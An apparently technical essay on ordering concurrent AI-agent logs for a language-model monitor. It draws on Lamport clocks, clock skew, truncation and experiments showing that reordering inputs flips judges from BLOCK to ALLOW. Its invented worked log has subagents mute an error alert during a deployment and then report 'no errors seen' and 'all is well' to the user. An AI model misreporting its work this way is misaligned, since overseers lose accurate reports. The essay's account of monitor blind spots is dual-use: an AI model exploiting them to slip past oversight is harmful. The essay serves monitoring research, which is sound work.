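# Ordering Concurrent Agent Logs for a Language-Model Monitor

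## Why concurrent agent logs have no single order

Developers often run several AI agents on one job at the same time and have another language model check the agents' logs for signs of harm or error. This monitor reads the logs as a single text, so someone has to put the agents' actions in order, and often nothing in the logs determines that order.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, which is a request to an outside program, for example to run a command, open a file or send an email. The surrounding software appends the tool's output to the conversation, and the next step begins. The record of these steps is the agent's log. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer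 and colleagues, 2026) uses "log" for any record that comes from using an AI system: prompts, responses, reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs, and metadata such as timestamps. An event is one logged action or observation of one agent, such as a model call, a file read or a message.

A monitor is a second system that reads the log and flags what looks harmful or wrong. The monitors discussed here are language models, which read their input as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Pramod and colleagues therefore write the log as an ordered list of messages, each with a sender, a receiver and content. Working tools also present messages in order. Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, the documentation for a component of the open-source library Inspect Scout, describes a plain-text message history in which each message has a number, so that the model can refer to it.

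A single agent's steps already form this list, because each step of the loop reads the result of the previous one, but several agents produce several lists. One request can lead to many agents even if the developer did not plan for it. Anthropic's documentation for its toolkit for building agents on Claude models describes subagents, separate agent instances that a main agent starts for smaller tasks. By default, a subagent runs in the background and reports to the main agent in a later turn. The report contains only the final message. The subagent's tool calls stay in its own conversation, which the software stores in a separate file. Subagents can start further subagents, and some can send messages to one another by name.

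So the monitor's operator starts with several agents' log files and has to combine them into one text for the monitor. A serialization is the single sequence that results.

The choice of order can affect a monitor's score even when it doesn't change what the monitor detects. Pramod and colleagues give credit only if the monitor's first alarm falls inside a "harm window", which runs from the agent's first harmful commitment to the tool call that carries out the harmful goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends out the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 1 is too early and one at message 71 is too late. Their benchmark has one central agent, so those numbers are unambiguous. With two agents running in parallel, an alarm on something agent B did could land before or after agent A's harmful call, depending on how the two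 logs are interleaved.

### A worked log

In the following invented log, an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to other agents) starts two subagents, A and B. Times are in seconds.

| Event | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | 0 | The orchestrator starts A, to deploy a build, and B, to test it and quiet a noisy alert |
| B1 | 4 | B runs the tests and one fails |
| A1 | 6 | A packages the build |
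| B2 | 10 | B mutes the error alert |
| B3 | 12 | B writes "one test fails; alert muted" in a shared file |
| A2 | 15 | A reads the file |
| A3 | 18 | A deploys |
| B4 | 40 | B unmutes the alert |
| A4 | 42 | A reports "deployed, no errors seen" |
| B5 | 45 | B reports "alert fixed" |
| O2 | 50 | The orchestrator tells the user that all is well |

A competent monitor should find four facts in it:

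- **F1:** a build with a failing test was deployed.
- **F2:** A had read the note before deploying.
- **F3:** the alert was muted at the moment of deployment.
- **F4:** the agent that saw the test fail also muted the alert.

None of them is visible in the orchestrator's own file. If subagents return only their final messages, that file contains just the launch, two positive reports and the closing message to the user. The monitor therefore needs the subagents' events too, which raises the question of how to order events from separate logs.

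### What "happened before" means

Computer scientists ran into this long before there were language models. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that exchange messages, and defined an ordering of their events that uses no clock at all. A process, for him, is just a sequence of events. He writes a → b for "a happened before b", and the relation holds in these cases and no others:

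1. a and b belong to the same process, and a comes earlier in it;
2. a is the sending of a message and b is the receipt of that message;
3. a → c and c → b for some event c, so that a chain of steps leads from a to b.

Two distinct events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Concurrent events need not be simultaneous. In the worked log, A deploys at 18 seconds (A3) and B unmutes the alert at 40 seconds (B4), but these events are concurrent because the log's messages could not have carried information from either event to the other.

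Lamport explains a → b as meaning that a can causally affect b, whether or not it does. If an agent receives a warning and ignores it, the warning still happened before whatever the agent does next.

The relation is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs of events and leaves others unranked. A linear extension is a sequence of all the events that respects every ranked pair. How many does the worked log have? Suppose that the only communications on record are the orchestrator's launch of A and B and the two final reports. Then O1 comes first, since it starts everything, and O2 comes last, since it follows both reports. Between them lie nine places for the four events of A and the five of B. Each agent's events keep their own order, so the sequence is fixed once we choose which four of the nine places go to A:

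C(9,4) = 9! / (4! × 5!) = 126.

This gives 126 different texts, all consistent with what the launches and reports establish. The number grows very fast with the number of events, and two subagents with fifty events each would give about 10^29 texts.

Lamport also showed how to put all the events in one sequence. Each process keeps a counter and advances it between events. Every message carries the sender's current count, and the receiver makes sure its own counter is higher than that count before it records the receipt. Whenever a → b, the count at a is lower than the count at b, so sorting all events by count gives a linear extension. Events of different processes can have equal counts, and Lamport orders those by an arbitrary ranking of the processes. A rule that orders events the sort leaves tied is called a tie-break rule.

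Lamport acknowledges that the resulting sequence is partly arbitrary. Different counters give different sequences, and any sequence that respects happened-before can be produced by some valid set of counters. Only the partial order, he writes, "is uniquely determined by the system of events". He wanted computers to agree on whose turn it was to use a shared resource, so an arbitrary choice was harmless as long as every computer made the same one. A monitor, however, may mistake the arbitrary part of the sequence for the order in which events actually happened.

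A further difficulty is what Lamport called anomalous behaviour. Someone issues a request on one computer, then phones a friend, who issues a second request on a different computer. The second request may get the lower number. No procedure that works only from events inside the system can prevent this, because the phone call took place outside it. A hidden channel is a path of influence, like this call, that the log does not record as communication.

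The shared file in the worked log can easily create an unrecorded dependency. If the software records file operations as private tool calls of A and B, nothing connects B3 to A2, and a sequence in which A opens the file before B has written the note is as valid as any other. If the log also records B3 → A2, at least three of B's events must come before A2. If exactly three do, A1 can go in 4 places and the remaining events can be interleaved in 6 ways, which gives 24 sequences. If four do, there are 15 sequences, and if all five do, there are 6. The added dependency rules out 81 of the original 126 sequences, almost two thirds, because in those A reads the file too early to have seen the warning. The other 45 sequences are still possible.

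Lamport gives two ways to handle the phone call. The first caller can tell his friend the number of his request, and the friend can ask for a higher one. Or the system can use physical clocks, provided that they agree closely enough. They must satisfy ε/(1 − κ) ≤ μ, where ε bounds the disagreement between any two clocks, κ bounds the error in a clock's rate (about one part in a million for an ordinary crystal clock), and μ is a time shorter than any message needs to travel between processes. Because κ is tiny, the clocks must in effect agree to within the shortest time in which one process can affect another.

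### The relation in agent systems

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents almost unchanged. It models an execution as a partially ordered set of events, because agents, tools and users act independently and "there need not be a single meaningful global order". Its happens-before relation uses the same rules as Lamport's and adds one for tools. Events of the same entity follow that entity's own order. A message comes before whatever its recipient does after observing it. A tool call comes before its result, and the result comes before any later event that uses it. The relation is transitive, as Lamport's is.

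In this model, an "entity" can also be a tool, a database or a file system. If the file system counts as an entity with its own sequence of events, then its reply to B's write comes before its reply to A's read, and the link from B3 to A2 follows from the definition. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reaches a similar result with a shared memory, in which a cell's value at a given time is the last value written to it before then. In both cases, some component has to observe both agents' accesses and put them in order, which two transcripts in separate files do not do.

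Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE on this model. The system intercepts an agent's actions and checks them against formal rules before they take effect. It keeps a graph of events with an edge wherever one may depend on another. Since nobody can tell which part of its context a language model used, FORGE gives each model message an edge from every message in the history that the model received. It deliberately includes these extra edges because a missing edge would hide part of the execution from the rules, though a superfluous one may cause the system to block something harmless. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads, adding FORGE's rules to a prompt-based defence cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. The comparison is with agents that have no such rules, so it does not isolate what the partial order contributes over a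 plain list. The rule engine also queries the graph directly, so it does not need to serialize it.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) is about the difference between what happened before an agent acted and what the agent could have known. In one example, one agent tests a patch, another scans it for security problems, and a third, the Committer, decides whether to merge it. The tester reports a pass, then finds a failure and sends an update, but the update is still in transit when the Committer decides. Someone who sorts the log by sending time sees a failure followed by a merge, and would block the merge. But the Committer had seen only the pass, and the merge was permissible given what it had seen. Both descriptions are correct, but judging the Committer's conduct requires the second, because it describes what the Committer could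 have known rather than the state of the patch.

*Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) argues that a monitor or its operator generally can't work out the influences between events from timestamps afterwards. If a log lists the events r, a, b, c in order of time, each event may have caused the next, or r may have caused the other three separately. The timed list is identical in both cases. Foldvik concludes that agents should record the causes while they run. However, his own format allows each event exactly one cause, which is too few for the worked log, where A2 follows both A's previous step and B's note, and O2 follows two reports. This restriction is a serious loss for a monitor looking for influence between agents, but Foldvik adopts it knowingly, arguing that a parent agent has no principled way of telling which of a subagent's internal events informed the parent's next move.

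Repeated runs can help answer a somewhat different question: which steps of a task must come before others. *De-Linearizing Agent Traces* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats the traces of many successful runs as noisy linear extensions of one underlying order and infers that order from them. In its cloud-computing example, some runs create the network switch before the security group and others after it, which suggests that the order of those two steps does not matter. The inference works only if the runs vary enough to show both orders. It recovers the logic of the task, whereas happened-before concerns one particular run. For example, a build should pass its tests before anyone deploys it, but in the worked log, A deployed regardless. The method also avoids summing over all linear extensions, because counting them is in general #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest counting problems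 known. Showing a monitor every valid sequence is likewise impractical for large logs.

It is also unsafe to discard the order in which events occurred and rely on rerunning the agents. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) restarted 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems from the original task, with the model's sampling temperature set to zero to reduce randomness. Only 67.97% of the reruns reproduced the same failure. Replaying the recorded model and tool results raised this to 80.78%. Their logging system stores the dependency graph and the observed order separately, because the graph alone may permit several valid schedules. Storing both seems right for monitoring too, since neither can replace the other and an operator with both can produce whichever serialization is useful.

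### Four serializations

There are four obvious ways to make the sequence:

- *Wall-clock order* sorts all events by their recorded timestamps.
- *Causal order*, also called a topological order, puts every event after all the events known to have happened before it, and leaves the rest to a tie-break rule.
- *Grouping by agent* gives the events of each agent or subagent as one block.
- *Grouping by task thread* gathers all the events that serve one piece of work, whichever agent carried them out.

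The facts F1 to F4 do not all depend on the same information. F4 concerns only B's sequence, where B1 comes just before B2, so a reader needs to know only which agent did what. F2 depends on the link between B3 and A2 through the file. If the log keeps the file's contents with A's read, A's record shows what A had read when it deployed. If the log keeps only the file's name, the monitor has to connect B3 with A2 itself.

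F3 is about timing. The chain B2 → B3 → A2 → A3, which runs through the file, shows that the muting came before the deployment. No chain connects the deployment to the unmuting at B4, so the only evidence that the alert was still silent when A deployed is the timestamps, which read 18 for the deployment and 40 for the unmuting.

F1 connects B's test result to A's deployment through O1, which gave both agents the same build. F1 is true in all 126 sequences, but in some of them the test fails only after A has deployed. A monitor given one of those sequences could reasonably report bad luck, even though the timestamps show that A had fourteen seconds to stop after the test failed.

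## How much the order of a text changes a language model's verdict

Only experiments can show whether a monitor would judge A differently if the worked log were put in a different valid order. The closest experiments used related material: packets of evidence, lists of dated facts, and traces of a single agent.

### The same evidence in different orders

Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, studied language-model judges that authorize tool calls. Such a judge reads a proposed action before the agent carries it out and answers ALLOW, BLOCK or ASK, where ASK refers the decision to the user. They took 98 consequential proposals, not selected by outcome, from τ²-bench, a benchmark of conversations between users and tool-using agents. They turned each proposal into a JSON packet with named fields containing the policy, the conversation and the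 proposed call. Each judge received every packet with its fields in one standard ("canonical") order and in ten random orders, except K2-Horizon-375B, which received eight random orders, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which was added later and received six. The content stayed the same to the byte. Each judge also received the canonical version again, unchanged.

| Judge | Proposals with differing decisions across orders | Proposals with differing decisions across identical repeats | Pairs of random orders with differing decisions |
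|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7 of 98 (7%) | 1 of 98 | 3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17 of 98 (17%) | 0 of 98 | 7% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 25 of 98 (26%) | 4 of 97 | 8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64 of 98 (65%) | 0 of 98 | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87 of 98 (89%) | 2 of 98 | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88 of 98 (90%) | 0 of 98 | 39% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89 of 98 (91%) | 0 of 98 | 39% |

A proposal counts in the first column of figures if any two of its presentations got different answers, so that figure grows with the number of orders tried. The last column avoids this by giving the chance that two random orders of one packet produce different decisions. For two identical presentations, that chance is between 0 and 2.8% for the six judges of the main study. Gemini was tested on only seven orders, but it keeps its lead when the other judges are compared on the same seven, where they split on 13–85% of the proposals.

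The judges whose verdicts changed less often with the order made more serious changes. For the three most stable judges, every proposal whose verdict changed got ALLOW under one order and BLOCK under another, whereas most of the changes by Gemma, Llama and Mistral were between ALLOW and ASK. Depending on the judge, 71–86% of the proposals that the six main judges did not allow in canonical order were allowed in at least one random order. This matters for security because whoever submits the request can choose its order, so Bounite and Iklassov propose requiring agreement across several secret orders.

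The 98 proposals come without correct answers, so the experiment measures consistency only. A judge that allowed everything would have scored perfectly.

### Why the rerun is necessary

The other columns would be hard to interpret without the identical repeats, because language models can give different answers to the same input. Bounite and Iklassov found that an identical rerun changed 13.8% of outcomes for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon when the models acted as agents in a security benchmark. If a researcher runs a monitor once on wall-clock texts and once on causal texts, and a tenth of the verdicts differ, the order may have caused the difference, or the monitor's verdicts may vary that much between identical runs. Bounite and Iklassov call the disagreement between two identical runs the *floor*, and only disagreement above it is evidence of an effect.

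Order can affect the outcome even when runs with different orders disagree no more often than runs with the same order. For example, if a case succeeds 50% of the time under one order and 60% under another, two runs with different orders disagree half the time, and so do two runs with the first order. On a noisy system, a researcher has to run each order many times and compare the success rates.

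An overall score can also stay the same while individual outcomes change. In the same benchmark, 7.0% of Gemma-3-27B's outcomes changed between two runs that differed only in a random seed, which altered the order of the agent's tools. The attack success rate was 8.2% in both runs because the changes cancelled out. A monitor's detection rate could likewise stay level while the monitor catches different incidents.

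The order of the fields in these JSON packets carries no meaning, so a perfect judge would ignore it, and any change of decision when they are reordered is a fault. The order of a log, however, is partly content. Bounite and Iklassov exclude the turns of a conversation from their reordering method because their order is content too. In the log, B1 comes before B2 because B saw the test fail and then muted the alert, and a good monitor would take this into account. A monitor that judges A more harshly because the timestamps put the failure before the deployment has also used real information.

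### Dated facts, sorted or grouped

Dated facts resemble log events more closely, since time is part of what they state. Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues (2024), in *Test of Time*, generated artificial facts, each of which places two entities in some relation from a start year to an end year. The entities have names like E69, so a model can't answer from memory. They posed 2,800 questions of eight types, 560 for each of five orders of the facts. The models are now old (GPT-4 here means its Turbo version), and the figures are percentages of correct answers:

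| Order of the facts | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | 45.71 | 60.71 | 63.04 |
| By start time, then relation | 47.68 | 60.54 | 64.64 |
| By start time, then target entity | 49.11 | 61.61 | 65.18 |
| By relation, then start time | 54.29 | 65.36 | 68.57 |
| By target entity, then start time | 73.57 | 62.60 | 75.00 |

Claude and Gemini did worst with shuffled facts and best with facts grouped by target entity, a pattern Fatemi and colleagues describe as consistent. GPT-4, however, did best with facts grouped by relation, and it did slightly better with shuffled facts than with one of the time-sorted lists, a difference equivalent to one question in 560.

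The more robust pattern is that sorting by time first hardly helped any model. Compared with shuffling, it changed accuracy by −0.2 to +3.4 points, while grouping the facts first and sorting by time within each group raised accuracy by 1.9 to 27.9 points. Grouping probably helps because many of the questions concern one entity or one relation (who first held a role, who came just before whom), and it puts the candidate answers next to each other. The published comparison averages over all question types, so it doesn't test this explanation.

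If the explanation is right, the best order depends on what the reader wants to know. Grouping by agent would suit F4, the fact that the same agent saw the failure and muted the alert, because it concerns one agent. F3 concerns the state of one thing at the time of another event. Fatemi and colleagues tested the three models on questions of this form, and they scored 50, 67 and 71%, compared with around 90% when they only had to find the date something started or ended.

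Each fact in *Test of Time* includes its own dates, so a careful reader could work out the order of events however the facts were listed. Changing the order of the list still shifted Claude's score by almost 28 points. A monitor is in a similar position if its text keeps the timestamps. If the operator removes them, the order of the text is the only sign of when anything happened.

### Overlapping intervals and long timelines

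F3 is also awkward because it concerns an interval, with the deployment falling inside the period when the alert is silent. *Living in the Moment* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of reasoning with 4,748 questions about facts that hold at the same time, drawn from Wikidata. With all the relevant facts in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 92.7 out of 100 when the two facts covered exactly the same period (humans scored 97.7), 59.4 when they partly overlapped (humans 92.3), and 50.1 when one lay within the other (humans 84.5). Humans also found the third case hardest, but their scores fell far less.

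These results are from 2024, and models have since improved greatly at some related tasks. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, gave models shuffled lists of historical events to sort. They first checked that the model knew the year of each event, so that errors would reflect bad sorting and not ignorance. GPT-4.1 sorted every pair correctly, but got only 45% of lists of five exactly right, 10% of lists of ten, and none of the lists of twenty.

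Most of those errors were small. On lists of twenty, Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair, averaged 0.87, or about 12 wrong pairs out of 190. A monitor that made similar errors would usually get the rough order right and sometimes get a particular pair wrong. But a verdict can depend on a single pair, such as whether the test failed before or after the deployment.

At medium or high reasoning effort, GPT-5 sorted every list perfectly, whatever the length, but at low or minimal effort its results got worse as the lists grew, as the older models' results did. The lower settings cost less, so an operator whose monitor reads every log of a large system has an obvious motive to choose them.

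The models in Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman's experiment had to recall the dates, whereas a monitor can read them in the log, which should be easier. But logs are much longer than these lists, and sorting is only part of what a monitor does. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked models which statements about US presidents were chronologically possible. Accuracy was above 90% in the basic version but declined when the answer depended on the overlapping lifetimes of several people, because the models increasingly failed to recognize overlaps in time, which make up most of a concurrent log.

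### Different renderings of one agent's trace

The COMPREHEND experiment in *Parsing the Stream* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) measures what a language model can extract from different texts made from the same trace. It uses twelve long sessions from real agent logs (112 megabytes in all) and six types of monitoring question, such as which files the agent touched, what the last error was and what the user last asked for. A program grades the answers against the record.

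The two readers, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, received one of three texts. The *raw tail* is the end of the original file, up to 100,000 characters. The *flat log* condenses the whole run to fit the same limit. The *compiled view* is a short page, computed by software from the trace, that lists the goal, current step, counters and files. Over all questions, the view scored 0.871 with Sonnet and 0.850 with Haiku, while the raw tail scored about 0.48 with either reader. The view also used about a fourteenth as many tokens as the raw tail. One of the six question types, on unfinished tool calls, is nearly uninformative because the answer was "none" in eleven of the twelve sessions. The first two columns of figures below exclude it. The other two cover all questions on twelve artificial sessions that Pakhomov and Nijkamp generated so that others could check the result.

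| Text | Sonnet 5, real | Haiku 4.5, real | Sonnet 5, artificial | Haiku 4.5, artificial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw tail | 0.385 | 0.382 | 0.673 | 0.600 |
| Flat log | 0.554 | 0.432 | 0.722 | 0.638 |
| Compiled view | 0.850 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.944 |

The rendering made far more difference than the choice of model. However, the comparison favors the view, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions together with it and the page displays the requested fields by name. They acknowledge this and treat the token savings as the result that should transfer.

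The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of order, because the three texts differ in length and in what they leave out. On the list of touched files, Sonnet scored 0.13 with the raw tail, 0.71 with the flat log and 1.0 with the view, mostly because the early files don't appear at the end of a long file. The experiment didn't test concurrent agents either. Both the flat log and the view exclude subagents' records, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp say they have not tested logs of several agents.

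Leaving out steps also has a large effect on verdicts. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven language models the same agent runs in full and with some steps hidden. When they hid the steps of a delegated subtask and kept only its returned result, as in the orchestrator's file of the worked log, 30.9% of the verdicts that had been correct became wrong or unusable. The figure was 31.0% when they merged several low-level steps into one, and 20.3% when they shortened the history. Restoring the missing steps made 85.5% of the lost verdicts correct again. A comparison of serializations must therefore keep the events identical to measure the effect of order rather than omission.

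### Predictions for concurrent logs

Breaking ties differently in a causal order will probably change some of a monitor's verdicts, as reordering a JSON packet did in the judge experiment, and weaker monitors will probably change more. The cases are similar because, without timestamps, two linear extensions of the same happened-before relation contain the same information, just as two orders of a JSON packet do. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, because it ranged from 7% to 91% across seven judges on the same proposals, and because moving an event in a log, unlike moving a JSON field, suggests a different course of events. That difference could make the effect larger in logs, though printing timestamps or noting which events are concurrent might reduce it.

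A fixed tie-break rule would make the text reproducible, but it could still favour one side. Bounite and Iklassov sorted the tool list in their security benchmark alphabetically and then in reverse, and the alphabetical list raised the rate of successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 29.5% to 48.2%. The names of the attackers' tools all began with capital letters, which sort first. The benchmark tested an agent choosing tools, not a monitor, but a rule that breaks ties by agent name could go wrong in the same way. For example, if every reviewing agent's name starts with "review", its comments would always come after the actions of "builder" in a tie.

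This evidence doesn't settle whether wall-clock order or grouping is better for a monitor. The results in *Test of Time* favour grouping, but they come from old models. In a log, the paper's "target entity" could be the agent, the piece of work or the object acted on. Grouping the worked log by object would put the muting and unmuting of the alert in one group and the deployment in another, so the reader would still have to combine two groups to find F3.

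The log's length may matter more than any of this, because when the log exceeds the monitor's input limit, the order determines which events are cut. If only the last five events of the worked log fit, the text in wall-clock order keeps the deployment, the unmuting and three reassuring messages, but loses the failed test, the muting and the note. If the operator groups events by agent and puts B last, the same limit keeps everything B did but loses the deployment, which makes F4 easy to find and F1 impossible to find.

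A proper test would give one monitor the same events in each of the four orders, run each unchanged text more than once, and use several tie-breaks wherever the order is undetermined. Gemma-3-27B's decisions differed on 26% of the pairs of random orders. If the verdicts of a similarly changeable monitor differed on 20% of the cases between one wall-clock text and one causal text, that would not show that either ordering principle had an effect of its own.

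## Sorting by wall-clock timestamp

The most familiar way to combine several logs is to sort their events by time. Most logs already contain timestamps, so this takes little preparation, but the operator still has to make choices that affect what the monitor reads.

### Building the sequence

An action has a start time and an end time, and its log entry also has the time it arrived at the server that collects the logs. Engineers who trace requests through many machines store the start and end of each named operation in a record called a span. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure* (Elbakoury and Sharma, 2026) adds that a span records which machine produced it and which larger operation it belongs to.

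Suppose that A's deployment in the worked log (A3) began at 18 seconds and finished at 41. B unmuted the alert at 40. The deployment comes before the unmuting if the operator sorts by start time, but after it if the operator sorts by end time. In the second case, the alert seems to have been working when A deployed, and F3 disappears. Neither order shows that B unmuted the alert during the deployment, because a one-line entry puts the whole action at a single point in the log.

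Logging the start and end of each action on separate lines solves this problem. The log then shows that A starts deploying (18), B unmutes the alert (40), and A finishes deploying (41). *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems* (2026) does the same in its formal model, where each operation consists of an invocation and a response, and the history lists both in real-time order. Agent logs often contain both lines already, since a tool call and its result are separate messages. Other agents' lines may appear between a call and its result, so each pair needs a shared identifier.

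During a model call, the model can only use what was in its input when the call started, and other agents can only react to its output after the call ends. If a warning arrives between those times, the agent can't have taken it into account. Sorting a one-line entry for the call by its end time would put the warning before the decision and make the agent look careless.

Arrival times all come from the log server's clock, so it doesn't matter if the agents' own clocks disagree. But arrival times also depend on how entries reach the server. If B's machine uploads its whole log at 45 seconds, all of B's events arrive after A's report at 42, and the monitor reads that A deployed before B had run any tests. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) describes a similar problem with recording evidence on a blockchain, where the order of records may reflect batching, fees and confirmation delays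 rather than the order of the work, and the chain proves only that a record existed no later than a certain time. An arrival time likewise gives only the latest time an event could have happened, so it's worth keeping the agent's own timestamp as well.

Once the operator has chosen a timestamp, the software can merge the logs. It compares the first unused event of each log, writes down the earliest, and repeats. This is safer than sorting all the events together, because a clock may jump backwards when it is corrected. Suppose B's clock is seven seconds fast when B mutes the alert (B2, stamped 17) and correct again when B writes the note (B3, stamped 12). A plain sort would put the note before the muting, reversing B's own sequence. The merge preserves each agent's sequence, but it can't correct the order between agents. Here the note has to wait until after B2, so the merge writes A's read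 (A2, stamped 15) before both.

Events with equal timestamps need a tie-break rule. Ties are rare if the software records milliseconds, but common if it rounds to coarser units. With timestamps in whole minutes, all eleven events of the worked log would tie, and the tie-break rule alone would determine their "wall-clock order".

### The merge in the misuse benchmark

Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on runs with one central agent, but in an appendix they extend their definitions to several agents. Each agent has its own trace, and the monitor may see the union of all the traces, ordered by time. This union also fits their definition of a trace, so the same kind of monitor can read it.

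Each internal message appears in the union twice, once as sent and once as received. In the worked log, the orchestrator sends two launch messages and receives two reports. These four messages take up eight lines, and the text grows from eleven lines to sixteen. The extra lines are useful when a message takes time to arrive. In Bollig's example, the Committer approved a patch while an update about a failed test was still in transit. The received copy of the update would come after the approval, showing that the Committer hadn't seen the update when it approved the patch.

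In a subagent's trace, the orchestrator takes the role of the user, so the received copy of its instruction looks like a message from a person. An operator who merges the traces should probably restore the real sender, or the monitor may attribute the orchestrator's own instructions to the human. The definition requires the deployer to control all the agents, since the union can't include traces the deployer doesn't have. It specifies that the union is "ordered by time", but not which clock or tie-break rule to use.

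### The worked log in time order

The table shows the worked log with correct clocks and then with B's clock seven seconds fast. The recorded times are in brackets.

| Line | Correct clocks | B's clock 7 seconds fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O1 (0) starts A and B | O1 (0) starts A and B |
| 2 | B1 (4) a test fails | A1 (6) packages the build |
| 3 | A1 (6) packages the build | B1 (11) a test fails |
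| 4 | B2 (10) mutes the alert | A2 (15) reads the file |
| 5 | B3 (12) writes the note | B2 (17) mutes the alert |
| 6 | A2 (15) reads the file | A3 (18) deploys |
| 7 | A3 (18) deploys | B3 (19) writes the note |
| 8 | B4 (40) unmutes the alert | A4 (42) reports success |
| 9 | A4 (42) reports success | B4 (47) unmutes the alert |
| 10 | B5 (45) reports "alert fixed" | O2 (50) says all is well |
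| 11 | O2 (50) says all is well | B5 (52) reports "alert fixed" |

With correct clocks, F3 is easy to find because the muting, the deployment and the unmuting appear in that order. F1 is also clear, because the failed test comes well before the deployment.

Sorting by timestamp interleaves the agents' entries, which makes each agent's actions harder to follow. The agent changes at eight of the ten transitions between lines. B's failed test and its muting of the alert (F4) are consecutive in B's own log, but here A's packaging comes between them. This is a small obstacle in a log with two subagents, but it grows with the number of agents.

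With B's clock seven seconds fast, the log shows A reading the file at 15 and B writing the note at 19, so A seems to have deployed without knowing about the warning. F2 disappears unless the log also kept the file's contents with A's read, in which case a careful monitor would notice that A had read a note that didn't yet exist. F3 remains, but only by one second, because the muting is now stamped 17 and the deployment 18.

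The last two lines of the skewed log show the error. At 50, the orchestrator tells the user that all is well, but B's report, which the orchestrator was waiting for, is timestamped 52. A message can't influence anything before it is sent, so at least one clock must be wrong.

The recorded messages reveal an error in B's clock but don't settle whether A saw the warning. If the other clocks agree, B's clock is at least two seconds fast, because its report is stamped two seconds after the orchestrator's reply. It is at most eleven seconds fast, because the launch was at 0 and B's first event is stamped 11. The note is stamped 19 and A's read 15, so the note came first only if B's clock is more than four seconds fast. Correcting the clock by the minimum two seconds would move the note to 17, still after the read, but the actual error could be larger.

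A smaller clock error would be worse in one respect, because no recorded message would contradict the resulting order. If B's clock were four seconds fast, the note would have the time 16 and still come after A's read, but B's report would have the time 49 and come before the orchestrator's reply, and the order would be wrong about F2.

### How far clocks disagree

In *Time, Causality, and Observability Failures in Distributed AI Inference Systems*, Sharma, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested how much clock disagreement a real system tolerates. They ran a language-model pipeline with each stage on a separate machine, shifted one stage's timestamps by 0 to 50 milliseconds, and counted "negative spans", cases in which a message appears to arrive before it was sent. They found none with shifts of up to 3 milliseconds and clear violations at 5 milliseconds. The pipeline's output stayed correct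 and its speed barely changed, so an operator watching only those would not have noticed the violations.

Their explanation is essentially Lamport's condition for physical clocks, which requires the clocks to agree to within the shortest time in which one event can influence another. In their pipeline, that time was mostly message travel and buffering, so a disagreement of a few milliseconds was enough to cause errors, although the model took far longer to run. In the worked log, the shortest such interval between agents is the three seconds from B's note to A's read.

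Sharma and colleagues suggest a warning signal that switches on whenever a negative span has occurred in the last 30 seconds. The signal would be easy to add to a monitor's input, but it can only use recorded messages. In the worked log, the influence through the shared file is faster than B's report to the orchestrator, so a clock that is four seconds fast passes the check but still reverses the order of the file events. The signal can also switch off without anyone correcting the clocks. In some of their longer runs, negative spans became rarer, probably because the clocks drifted relative to one another.

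Clock errors on ordinary servers are usually small. Elbakoury and Sharma give errors of 0.5 to 2 milliseconds for NTP, the usual protocol for setting a computer's clock over a network, and 50 to 100 nanoseconds for PTP, a more precise protocol. *V-TSN* (2026) measured average errors below 0.2 milliseconds even between machines connected over the public internet, and no machine had more than about 6.5% of its samples above 0.5 milliseconds.

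These errors matter a lot for hardware that exchanges data within microseconds. In a test on five physical machines with NTP, Elbakoury and Sharma found the order reversed in about 45% of 100,000 probes, which is hardly better than guessing. The errors matter much less for language-model agents, whose steps tend to take seconds. The closest two events in the worked log are two seconds apart, a thousand times the upper NTP figure.

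Synchronization can fail, however. During their early experiments, Sharma and colleagues found that some machines' clocks were more than 600 milliseconds off, and that the automatic synchronization services had sometimes reintroduced the error after a manual correction. Synchronization can also fail in the sandboxes where developers often run an agent's code, because a virtual machine or container may not receive its host's clock corrections.

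In *How Prisma Compute Keeps Time Accurate in Long-Running Applications*, Orlenko (2026) reports that a small virtual machine kept awake for about six hours drifted by 13.75 milliseconds an hour. At that rate, its clock would take about nine days to be off by three seconds, the gap between B's note and A's read. Scaleway's *I am experiencing clock drift with my container* (2025) gives a drift of about two seconds a day for an older version of the company's sandbox, which would reach three seconds after 36 hours. A Red Hat customer measured a drift of one millisecond every 20 to 30 seconds, which would reach three seconds within about a day. Red Hat has since fixed this by synchronizing the sandbox with its host, and Prisma also now sets the virtual machine's clock from the host's.

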